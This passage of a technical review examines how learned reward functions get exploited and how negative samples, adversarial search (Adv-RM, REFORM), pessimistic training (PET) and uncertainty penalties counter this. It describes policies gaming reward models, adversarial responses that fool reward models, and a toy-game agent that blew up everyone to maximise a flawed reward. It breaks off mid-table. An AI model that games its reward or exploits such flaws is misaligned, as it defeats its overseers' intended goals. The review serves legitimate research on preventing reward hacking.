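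Azad and colleagues illustrate the effect of negative samples in a two-dimensional toy maze, where noise can cover the area around a demonstrated position well. If a patch is centred one standard deviation of the noise from that position and has a radius of half a standard deviation, about 19 of 256 noisy copies would land in it. In the robot tasks, which have more dimensions, such a patch would almost never receive even one copy, so the maze does not show how well the method works in those tasks.

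A second test used expert trajectories from Relocate. Azad and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the trajectories and summed the learned rewards. The total fell as the noise increased. However, the negative samples used in training had the same kind of noise, and with Relocate's settings, training pushes the reward of a typical noisy copy almost to zero. The falling total therefore mainly shows that the network learned to give noisy trajectories lower rewards, as it was trained to do, although noise larger than the training noise does test some extrapolation.

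Real mistakes look different from independent noise. A hand that reaches two centimetres to the left of the ball stays there for many steps, its joint angles remain consistent with its position, and its fingers close smoothly without touching the ball. To test whether SR-Reward penalises such failures, an engineer could collect attempts by partly trained policies and check whether the learned return ranks them in the same order as the true return. Policies trained to maximise some other learned reward would be especially useful to include, because their failures would include departures from the data that optimisation had favoured, as well as accidents.

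The most direct test is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method. Azad and colleagues trained SparseQL with SR-Reward on the three ManiSkill2 tasks, with and without the negative samples. Performance with the negative samples was similar or better on every task, and the benefit was larger on the harder tasks. The exponential decay also did better than the linear decay from VINS, especially on StackCube, though SR-Reward's vector length puts linear decay at a disadvantage.

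The improvement from negative samples is unlikely to come from preventing exploitation. SparseQL trains only on actions in its dataset, so without negative samples the reward function scores only the expert's states and actions. Lowering rewards for other states and actions therefore cannot directly improve the policy.

The negative samples could still help by changing the rewards of the demonstrations, since the same network weights determine the rewards of both. Or the noisy copies in the policy's batch might help as extra training data. The ablation does not distinguish between these explanations. It also covers none of the D4RL tasks, where the decay is very different.

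Azad and colleagues claim that penalising rewards above 1 steadies training, but this still needs an ablation. The ablation should include a version that divides all rewards by a constant, which would show whether the smaller reward scale accounts for the benefit.

### Training an agent online

Azad and colleagues tested how SR-Reward performs when a policy can leave the data. They trained it on HalfCheetah demonstrations, froze it, and used it to train a new agent online for one million gradient steps. The agent learned with TD3, an algorithm that improves its policy by following the slope of a critic. A second TD3 agent learned from the true reward.

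The agent trained on SR-Reward performed notably worse. Negative samples improved the result somewhat but did not close the gap. Offline, the two rewards had produced almost equal scores on the same task under SparseQL (106.0 and 106.2). The offline comparison therefore did not indicate that SR-Reward would do worse once the agent generated its own data.

Azad and colleagues attribute the drop to inflated rewards far from the demonstrations, where the noisy copies give no protection. They recommend the method mainly for offline use for the same reason.

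Their explanation is plausible, but a poor result can also occur without any inflated reward. With HalfCheetah's settings, a robot that repeats one of the expert's actions while lying on its back keeps at least 85.5% of the target reward. If running earns 1 per step, a robot that does this for 1,000 steps could earn 855 or more, compared with 1,000 for running. The robot on its back never scores higher than the expert, but it would gain little reward by getting up. These figures are training targets, and the trained network may output different rewards so far from the data.

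The two explanations call for different remedies. A cap on rewards or more negative samples could help against falsely high rewards, but neither would help much if the reward barely distinguished running from lying still. In that case, a stronger penalty for unusual states or a reward that measures progress would be more useful. The result also comes from a single task, and SR-Reward might do better online in a manipulation task, where the length of its vector tends to rise towards the goal.

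### An experiment to separate the explanations

Training a new agent on a frozen reward is an established way to test that reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers mostly judge a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it, though the same reward can fail to train a new policy from scratch. They found that the severity of these failures can depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of data, and recommend more tests with new policies. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) applies this kind of test to another reward learned offline. It trains a new policy on the reward in a maze and a simulated kitchen, then measures the policy's performance in the original environment.

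An informative version of the test for SR-Reward would record the learned and true returns of the same policy throughout training, on several tasks and with several seeds. It would also compute the learned return of held-out expert demonstrations. If those demonstrations had a learned return of about 1,000 per episode and the new agent's true return was poor, the agent's learned return would indicate the cause.

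| Agent's learned return | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Far above 1,000 | The agent found falsely high rewards |
| About 1,000 | The reward does not distinguish good behaviour from bad |
| Far below 1,000 | The agent failed to maximise the learned reward |

The last outcome would need a follow-up, because an agent can fail to maximise a reward either because it is almost flat or because it is informative but hard to reach by exploration. It would help to start another agent from a cloned policy that can already run. If that agent's learned return rose while its true return fell, it would be exploiting the reward. If its learned return stayed level while its running deteriorated, the reward would be too flat to preserve good behaviour. If it kept running well, poor exploration probably caused the original failure.

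Another group of agents could train on the same reward with a hard cap, set at the highest value that the unseen demonstrations receive. A large improvement would suggest that falsely high rewards caused much of the problem. Running every version with and without negative samples would show what the samples contribute. It would also remove the ambiguity of the offline ablation, because TD3 would train only on the agent's real experience, with no noisy copies in its batch.

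The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested rewards that its method had corrected after a policy exploited them, by training new policies with different seeds and for more steps. The new policies were still close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The paper still warns that a corrected reward may stop working under longer training, and recommends training new policies for as many steps as the method used during the correction. SR-Reward's negative samples involve no policy, so they give no similar basis for limiting the length of training.

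Azad and colleagues have published their code, including commands for training an agent and evaluating its best saved version, so other researchers could start by running the zero-reward control on ManiSkill2. They could also report the performance of each run's last policy alongside that of its best.

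## Negative samples taken from the policy or found by search

SR-Reward makes its negative samples from the demonstrations alone, so they stay near the demonstrations even when a policy goes elsewhere. Engineers can instead take negatives from the policy's behaviour, or search for inputs that the reward function scores highly and train it to score them lower. Both approaches put negatives where exploitation is likely, which random noise rarely does in high dimensions. However, the labels are less certain, because an input found by search may deserve its high score, whereas a random change to a good grasp usually makes it worse.

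### The policy's own behaviour

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) in 2016. It trains a classifier to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's and uses that classifier to supply the reward. Everything the policy does is therefore a negative sample. If the policy keeps returning to a state with a falsely high reward, the classifier soon has many examples of that state labelled "policy", and the reward there drops.

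Let $D(s)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that state $s$ came from the expert. If it trains on equal numbers of expert and policy states, the best possible classifier satisfies

$$\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)} = \frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit the state. For a state that the policy visits three times as often as the expert, $D$ is 0.25 and the ratio is one third.

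This ratio shows whether a state is typical of the expert, but not how far the task has progressed. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, add a measure of progress that they learn from videos of successful attempts. A network gives each frame a score, and training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to put later frames above earlier ones from the same video. A sigmoid turns the score into a progress value $p(s)$, which is 0.5 at the start of the task and approaches 1 as the task advances. The method multiplies $p(s)$ by the classifier's ratio raised to a power $\alpha$, and the reward is the logarithm of the product:

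$$\hat r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha\left[\log D(s) - \log(1-D(s))\right]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the reward discourages the policy from visiting states more often than the expert does.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the progress network wrongly gives 0.95 to a dead end in a maze. A useful state on the route has a progress value of 0.6. The expert and the policy visit it equally often, so the classifier term is zero and the reward is $\log 0.6$, or −0.51. Without the classifier term, the dead end would have a higher reward, −0.05. Once the policy visits the dead end nine times as often as the expert, the classifier term subtracts 2.20 and the reward falls to −2.25. Because of the sigmoid, a false progress value can raise a state's reward above the starting state's by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69. The classifier term has no such limit, and a $D$ of 0.999 adds 6.9.

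Yang and colleagues observed this correction in a simulated maze with 20 demonstrations. The progress network gave high values to regions that the expert never entered, and the classifier lowered them as the policy trained. In four of eight simulated robot tasks, the full method clearly beat all the alternatives, including a version without the classifier. On a real robot arm, the full method learned six tasks, each in under two hours of practice. In a sweeping task, GAIL left 60% of the objects on the table, while the full method left none. GAIL also failed to learn three other tasks. Because GAIL resembles the full method without the progress score, the real-robot comparison shows the value of measuring progress rather than that of the negatives.

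### What policy negatives cost

This approach does not suit someone who has only recorded data. The policy also has to make mistakes before the classifier can learn from them, which is acceptable for a tabletop robot but not for a car in traffic.

The reward also changes while the policy is learning from it. Suppose the critic has learned that a false region gives 1 per step forever, which is worth 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the classifier then cuts the reward there to 0. Each full update of the critic multiplies the old value by 0.99, so the value takes 69 updates to fall to 50. Meanwhile, the policy may still prefer the region, and the classifier may change again before the critic has caught up.

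If the negatives came only from the latest policy, the classifier could also stop giving low scores to a false region after the policy left it, and the policy could then return to that region. *Rank2Reward* reduces this risk by drawing negatives from a stored record of the policy's earlier behaviour. However, $D$ then compares the expert with a mixture of old and new policies, while the derivation of the reward assumes the current policy.

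When the policy behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier still receives the policy's states as negatives, so the best it can do is output 0.5 everywhere. The classifier can also learn irrelevant differences between the demonstrations and the policy's behaviour. Yang and colleagues report that their classifier is sensitive to changes in the background, so different lighting in the demonstrations could be enough to make it classify all the policy's behaviour as wrong.

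Luo and colleagues need no noisy copies or labels when they train VINS in the environment, because the environment supplies the true reward. A learned reward function has no such signal, so a person or an automated method has to decide which of the policy's actions were bad.

### Climbing the learned score

A search can also find negatives without running the policy in an environment. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) does this for design problems, such as choosing a robot's shape using a fixed set of earlier designs and their measured performance. A network $f$ learns to predict a design's performance, and an optimiser then searches for the design with the highest prediction. As with a learned reward, the optimiser tends to find designs whose performance the network overestimates.

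The method runs a small version of this search during training. It starts from recorded designs $x$ and repeatedly changes each one in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla f(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. After several steps, the result $x^+$ becomes the negative sample. The network then minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb E\left[f(x^+)\right] - \mathbb E\left[f(x)\right]\right)$$

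where $y$ is the measured performance. The first term fits the data. The second lowers the prediction at the end of each climb and raises it for the recorded designs. The final search climbs the finished model in the same way.

Climbing the model's score finds errors that random noise misses. Suppose inputs have 30 dimensions and the model's score has a false upward slope of 2 along one of them. A climb of length 0.55 along that dimension ends at a point whose score is 1.1 too high. Random noise of the same typical length changes the score by about 0.2, up or down, and these changes average to zero.

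There is no distance-decayed target here, so the equation itself determines how far a score falls. If the network could set each design's score separately, and a design made up a share $p(x)$ of the data and $\mu(x)$ of the climbs' end points, its best score would be

$$f(x) = y + \alpha\left(1-\frac{\mu(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the score falls by 1.0 for a design that the climbs reach three times as often as it appears in the data, and rises by 0.5 for a design that they never reach. The formula sets no lower limit on the score of a design that is not in the data, so that score keeps falling until the climbs stop ending there.

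The procedure needs no labels because it penalises any rise in score away from the data. This also lowers the scores of real improvements, which the final search is supposed to find, so $\alpha$ has to balance suppressing false gains against preserving real ones. The protection covers only the neighbourhood that the training climbs explore, and a longer final search could go beyond it.

An engineer could apply the same idea to SR-Reward by searching for higher learned reward from each recorded state and action instead of adding noise. Like noise, the search might produce states that no robot can occupy, and each step would require another pass through the network. But it would test the direction that matters most, the one in which the learned reward increases. Training on adversarial examples protected image classifiers much better than training on noise did.

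### A second reward model as judge

Text does not allow continuous steps along a slope, so a search for overrated responses has to choose among words. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target $R_1$, whose errors it is looking for, and a second model $R_2$ that stands in for a judge of quality. The attacking policy learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

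$$R_{adv} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the average score $R_1$ gives the original language model's responses to the same prompt, and $C$ is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. The policy therefore gets the highest reward by generating responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low.

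The weight $\lambda$ is about 10, which makes the reward favour responses that the second model scores low. Suppose one response scores 2 from the target and −1 from the second model, and another scores 5 and 1. With $\lambda$ at 1, their rewards are 3 and 4, so the policy is pushed towards the second response, which both models score higher and which may well be good. With $\lambda$ at 10, the rewards are 12 and −5, so the policy is pushed towards the first. In tests with a gold reward model, equal weights reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%. An attack counted as successful if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below average.

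Adv-RM then keeps the responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each one with an ordinary, above-average-scoring response to the same prompt, labels the ordinary response as better, and adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons. It then retrains the target from scratch and repeats the attack. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that had performed very well on a standard benchmark. The table gives the share of attacks in which the reward model scored the attacking response higher but human evaluators judged it worse.

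| Source of the attacking response | Skywork, 27B | Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Nemotron, 340B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| Policy trained too long on the target | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 83% | 79% |

The middle row covers ordinary exploitation, in which policies trained on the target reward model for three times as long as was best for performance. In the gold-model tests, these policies still often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Using all of their output as negatives would have taught the reward model that many good responses were bad. Adv-RM found clearer failures because the second model directed the search to them.

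The three reward models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so negatives that fix one reward model may do little to fix another.

Nobody checks the labels before training. Human evaluators did not find the attacking response worse in 17% of the pairs for the 70B model and 21% for the 340B model. Errors at that rate would train the reward model to give some acceptable responses lower scores. A language-model judge is not an obvious replacement for the second reward model. For the 70B model, Llama 405B rated only 24% of the attacks as successful, compared with 83% for the human evaluators. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such judges may be vulnerable to the same attacks.

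Disagreement between the reward models is a good sign of low quality only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 for the attacking responses but −0.05 for ordinary ones. The search also cannot find errors that both models share. In the gold-model tests, the two models differed only in the random order of their training data, so a mistake in the data would probably have affected both.

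Policies trained with the retrained reward models kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with conventional reward models. The best policy was only slightly better in the gold-model tests, so the main benefit was that stopping training late did less harm. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 negatives made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the negatives being too similar to each other.

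### Steering a model that writes bad answers

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, take the label from the model that writes the response. Their method, REFORM, trains one language model on a preference dataset with all the labels reversed, so that it tends to write what people reject. This model proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks the one that maximises

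$$r(x, y_{<i}, y_i) + \alpha \log \pi^-(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $y_i$ is the candidate token and $\pi^-$ is the reversed model. The first term steers the text towards a high reward, and the second keeps it fluent. Reward models normally score complete responses, so the score of an unfinished one is only a rough guide. REFORM labels the result as bad because a model trained to write bad responses produced it.

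REFORM also searches for the opposite error, good responses that the reward model scores too low. A model trained on the correct labels proposes tokens, and REFORM picks those that lower the reward. In one example, a refusal to help build a bomb loses reward because some of its words are in capitals. The 2025 paper prints a plus sign before the fluency term in this search too, which would favour unlikely tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang changed it to a minus in a later version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026).

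REFORM applies the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, and keeps only variants that reverse the ranking. For a dataset of 42,537 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, that is at most about 2,100 pairs for each direction of search. It then retrains the reward model on the old and new pairs together. The robustness test alters responses with padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling. According to the later version of the paper, REFORM improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average for two language models, with little change in accuracy on unaltered responses. Policies trained on the new reward model were about as good as those trained on the original.

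This is weaker evidence about exploitation than it may seem, because REFORM's clear advantage over random edits was in finding good responses with low scores. Policies exploit bad responses with high scores. Random edits and prompts based on known attributes also found these, and REFORM's coverage dropped. Part of the reason may be that some responses labelled bad are good. A reward model is usually right, so steering the reversed model towards high reward also steers it towards good answers, and with enough steering it may write one. Pathmanathan and Huang used another language model to check samples for evaluation but trained on the variants without such a check. They suggest human judgements of the variants as an improvement.

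Correcting the undervalued responses is still useful, since it counteracts what Rashidinejad and Tian call Type II reward hacking, in which a policy abandons good behaviour because its reward is too low.

### Lowering the best of 64 responses

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do not try to decide whether a high-scoring response is bad. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model. For each prompt it samples 64 responses from the starting language model and picks the one with the highest reward, $y_{best}$. It then adjusts the reward model to minimise

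$$\mathbb E\left[r(y_{best}) - r(y_{ref})\right] + \beta\,\mathcal L(r)$$

where $y_{ref}$ is a reference response, usually a typical one from the same language model, and $\mathcal L$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the recorded comparisons. The first term lowers whichever response currently looks best. The second restores its score as far as the comparisons support it. The selection is repeated with the adjusted model, so the negatives change as the errors do.

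Suppose people preferred the selected response to the reference response in a share $q$ of the recorded comparisons, and both terms count this pair equally often. Trained on the comparisons alone, the reward model would predict a preference probability of $q$. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 10$, the first term adds pessimism by lowering the best prediction to $q - 0.1$, so a response that people preferred 80% of the time gets a predicted probability of 70%. If no comparison supports a response, its score keeps falling until another response replaces it as the best of 64.

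Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of online posts, using a language model with one billion parameters. They trained policies with PPO and used a larger language model to compare the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. KL divergence measures how far each policy moved from the reference model.

| Reward model | KL penalty in policy training | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
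| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| After PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| After PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model failed badly but the pessimistic one did not, even though the search during its training was much weaker than the optimisation that followed. Choosing the best of 64 responses can produce a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model that generated them, while the PPO policy reached 114. The correction evidently extended well beyond the responses PET had examined, at least on this task.

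The practical gain was small, however, since the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty had nearly the same win rate, 40.2%, and needed no extra training stage. PET did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where its policy scored 98.3% against 95.0% for the best alternative. Combining PET with the KL penalty reduced the win rate on summaries, which suggests the two together were too cautious.

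The paper also proves that, given enough data, the best-of-$n$ policy from an exact solution of the objective does nearly as well as any other best-of-$n$ policy that the comparisons cover. The proof assumes that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the possible shortfall grows with $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 14 when $R$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. The guarantee is therefore useful only for tightly bounded rewards, and it does not cover the PPO policies in the table.

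### Synthetic failures for robot rewards

Robot researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty about labels by constructing failures from recorded successes, because the way each failure is made determines its label. Yang and colleagues did this with 20,000 video clips of people handling objects. They trained a classifier on pairs consisting of a current frame and a goal frame. A pair was a positive example if both frames came from the same clip, and a negative one if the goal came from a different clip. In four videos chosen at random from the remaining clips, the reward generally rose when the goal was correct, and was lower and did not rise consistently when it was wrong.

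Mismatched pairs force the reward model to take the goal into account. Without them, it could reward any competent-looking movement. The equivalent for text is to use a response to a different prompt as the negative sample. Bukharin and colleagues found this a strong baseline, though policies trained more stably with Adv-RM.

ReWiND, which Jiahui Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, also changes the order of events by playing a successful video up to some point and then backwards. It trains the reward model to predict decreasing progress during the reversed part, where, for example, a gripper that had reached a cube appears to retreat from it. RoboReward, from 2026, pairs successful videos with instructions for other tasks and cuts videos short to produce partial successes.

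These negatives consist of real frames, so a reward model cannot identify them by the impossible joint positions that random noise creates. But a recombination of successful frames cannot show a cube slipping out of the gripper, or the fingers closing just beside it. Reversing a video can also produce events that never happen, such as spilled water flowing back into a cup, and the reward model may learn to detect those instead of the loss of progress. Changing the instruction can also cause a success to be labelled as a failure. A video of a robot opening a drawer is a failure at "close the drawer" but a success at "pull the handle".

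### Removing an exploit without teaching the goal

A reward model may learn the wrong task even when its negatives are correctly labelled. For example, *value generalisation value correction*, an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple video game called Humans, in which the player helps people past obstacles and off the right side of the screen. Each rescue makes a yellow score bar grow. The player can also blow people up, which makes a large yellow frowning face appear over the bar.

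A reward model trained on frames around each rescue learned mainly to recognise the growing bar. The model responded even more strongly to the frowning face, so an agent that maximised the model's reward blew up everyone it could. The post's remedy was to add this agent's highest-reward frames to the training data as negatives and train a new reward model. An agent trained on the new model saved nearly everyone.

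A reader who replied to the post tested what the new model had learned. In artificial frames where the bar grew but nobody was rescued, its response was 0.597, compared with 0.578 before the negatives were added. In frames where someone was rescued but the bar did not move, both models' responses were almost 0. The pattern held for every number of negatives from 0 to 720. The agent behaved well because the frowning face no longer produced reward, but the reward model still relied on the bar.

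The reader then added artificial positives, which were frames of real rescues redrawn so that the bar stayed still. As few as 40 raised the response to rescues without bar growth. The response to bar growth without a rescue also fell, from 0.516 to 0.191, although no frame of that kind had been labelled as negative. The reply does not give the number of runs, and both the game and the reward model are tiny, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not measure how common it is.

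Suppose the reward model could use any one of four rules: reward the bar, reward the rescue, require both, or accept either. All four fit the original data because the bar and the rescue always occur together there.

| Examples added to the data | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| Negatives showing the frowning face | All four |
| Negatives where the bar grows without a rescue | Rescue; both required |
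| Positives where a rescue leaves the bar unchanged | Rescue; either accepted |
| The last two together | Rescue only |

The table supports the claim that negatives taken from the agent's play could not separate the bar from the rescue, because the two always appear together in the game. This is narrower than the reader's conclusion that negatives can remove a hack but cannot help a model learn a concept. Artificial negatives could have ruled out the bar as a sufficient sign of success, just as the artificial positives ruled it out as a necessary one.

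The same limit applies to the negatives Adv-RM finds. Penalising text without punctuation removes one way to get an undeserved score, but it teaches the reward model little about what makes an answer correct. Artificial positives can supply some of that information. For example, if the reward model seems to favour length, a shortened version of a good answer that keeps its content can serve as a positive. But someone first has to suspect length, whereas a search for negatives can start without knowing which feature the reward model has wrongly learned.

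## When pessimism helps and when it backfires

PET, which repeatedly lowers the best-scoring of 64 responses, makes a reward model pessimistic by training it further. Engineers can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty from its scores:

$$r_{pess}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $u$ estimates how unfamiliar or uncertain the input is, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty requires no negative samples and applies to any input the policy produces, however far from the data. But it also lowers the reward for good behaviour that is missing from the data.

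### Why overestimates do more harm

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a reason to accept that cost. If $y^*$ is the best option and $r^*$ the true reward, choosing the option with the highest learned reward gives

$$\text{regret} \le \min_y\left([r^*(y^*) - r^*(y)] + [r^*(y) - \hat r(y)]\right) + \max_y\left(\hat r(y) - r^*(y)\right)$$

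A policy that picks the highest-scoring option does well if at least one good option is not scored much too low and no option is scored much too high. Suppose ten options are worth 1 and a thousand are worth 0. The reward function can score nine of the good options at 0 without harm, as long as it scores everything else correctly. But if it scores all ten correctly and gives one worthless option 1.5, the policy picks that option and earns 0.

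Buckman and colleagues also bound the regret of algorithms that subtract a share $\alpha$ of the uncertainty, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism). If the best policy has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the least certain policy has an uncertainty of 5, the bound falls from 5.1 without pessimism to 0.2 with full pessimism. If every policy has the same uncertainty, pessimism does not change the bound. Pessimism therefore helps when the data cover some good behaviour better than other behaviour.

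According to the paper, the best $\alpha$ generally lies between 0 and 1, but its bound never gets worse as $\alpha$ rises, because no policy's uncertainty exceeds the maximum over all policies. The argument for a moderate $\alpha$ therefore has to rest on typical performance, which a worst-case bound does not describe.

### Ways to measure unfamiliarity

Researchers often encourage an agent to explore by adding a bonus to its reward when it reaches states it cannot predict well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) subtracted such a bonus instead, which kept the policy close to the data. The resulting agent was competitive with the best offline methods of the time on simulated running and manipulation tasks.

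*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) points out that subtracting the bonus from the recorded rewards does little in offline training, because the bonus is close to zero for states and actions in the dataset. This penalty has to apply when the algorithm evaluates actions that are not in the dataset. SR-Reward's negative samples have the same limitation when SparseQL trains only on recorded actions.

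For language models, researchers have often trained several reward models and treated their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several ways of combining the scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

The average is over the possible rewards, and a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. Suppose three reward models score a response 5, 3 and −2, for an average of 2. The formula gives 1.55 at $\tau = 10$, −0.91 at $\tau = 1$ and −1.89 at $\tau = 0.1$, moving from the average towards the lowest score. When $\tau$ is large, the result is close to the average minus the common penalty on disagreement, which is the variance divided by $2\tau$.

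Running several large reward models is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimated uncertainty from a single one. Let $e$ be the reward model's last hidden representation of a response. Their estimate is proportional to

$$u = \sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum covers the responses in the preference data, $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is a positive constant. Take $c = 1$ and representations of length 1. If 99 training responses point in the same direction as the new one and the rest are perpendicular to it, $u$ is 0.1. If none point that way, $u$ is 1.

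AdvPO looks for one plausible set of final-layer weights that minimises the policy's average reward relative to reference responses. This is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, and their representations have equal length but point in opposite directions. Any change to the weights that lowers one reward raises the other by the same amount, so the average cannot fall, but separate penalties would lower both rewards.

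When GPT-4 and people judged the summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO in 75% of comparisons and lost in 18%. Part of this advantage comes from AdvPO's use of reference responses. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% of comparisons and lost 39%.

Later work kept the idea of adjustable pessimism. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a similar penalty, measured against the model's responses before reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) applies pessimism during policy training and reports that two standard methods needed a strong KL penalty to avoid exploitation, while its own methods did not need one.

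### Caution in best-of-n selection

*Best-of-n selection* samples $n$ responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. A larger $n$ makes the sample more likely to include a good response, but also more likely to include a bad one that the reward model overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, counter this second risk by penalising atypical responses.

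The penalty requires a second network, the predictor, which tries to reproduce the reward model's hidden representation after its tenth layer. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on up to 5,000 responses that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Nobody had to label the responses. The predictor becomes accurate on the kinds of response that the language model usually writes, and tends to make larger errors on others. The penalty is the squared error

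$$u(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $P$ is the prediction and $T$ is the actual representation.

The researchers rescaled the rewards and penalties to have the same spread. Their formula subtracts $\lambda u$ from the full reward, but their experiment labels describe a weighted combination, $(1-\lambda)\hat r - \lambda u$. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the penalty therefore counts four times as much as the reward in that combination.

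The table shows how often the selected response was correct. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. The predictor was not trained on either benchmark.

| Questions | Selection by | Best accuracy at any $n$ | Accuracy at $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
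| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Reward and penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward and penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly eliminated the decline in accuracy at large $n$. The paper reports that accuracy rose steadily with $n$, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. It also reports a relative improvement of 15.5%, comparing the combined method's best result with the reward model's result at $n = 512$. With both at $n = 512$, the improvement is 9.6 percentage points.

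On the other two test sets, selecting by the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward. The penalty alone picks the most typical of the 512 responses, so much of the benefit came from avoiding odd responses rather than from correcting the reward.

Many of the odd responses may simply have had the wrong format. The GSM8K prompt required a marker before the final answer, and the reward model sometimes gave higher scores to long explanations that left it out. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty filters out such responses. A useful control would be to discard every response without the marker and then select by reward alone. If accuracy no longer fell as $n$ grew, a format check could replace the predictor on this task.

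The choice of representation also mattered. With a randomly initialised network as the target, accuracy at $n = 512$ never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors halved the prediction error on typical responses but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well. The penalty depends on the difference in error between typical and unusual responses, so a more accurate predictor can be worse at detecting the unusual ones.

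The penalty is meant to detect responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model, but it detects responses that are unusual for the language model, and the two can differ. If the language model regularly makes a mistake that the reward model overrates, the predictor learns to treat that mistake as typical.

The paper's theorem covers a simplified case in which the reward model's errors lie only in directions where typical responses do not vary. As $n$ grows, the loss from pessimistic selection stays bounded, while the loss from ordinary selection keeps growing. But ordinary selection still improves with $n$ in this case, at 71% of the ideal rate if the errors vary as much as the true reward, so the theorem does not explain the fall in accuracy in the experiments.

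These experiments also involved no policy training. Choosing the best of 512 responses produces a KL divergence of at most 5.2 from the original model, far less than training with PPO can produce. A policy under training could learn to write responses that the predictor scores as typical and the reward model scores too highly. Tien and colleagues saw this kind of failure when their robot policy exploited a reward that included a penalty for behaviour outside the data.

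### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A penalty based on distance from the data treats a false improvement the same as a genuine one at the same distance. Suppose a policy always has a familiar option whose true reward and score are both 1. In half of all situations, the only alternative is a false improvement with a true reward of 0. In the other half, it is a genuine improvement whose true reward and score are both 2. Both alternatives are equally far from the data, so the penalty lowers their scores by the same amount. The table gives the policy's average true reward for two possible scores of the false improvement.

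| Penalty | False improvement scores 1.5 | False improvement scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
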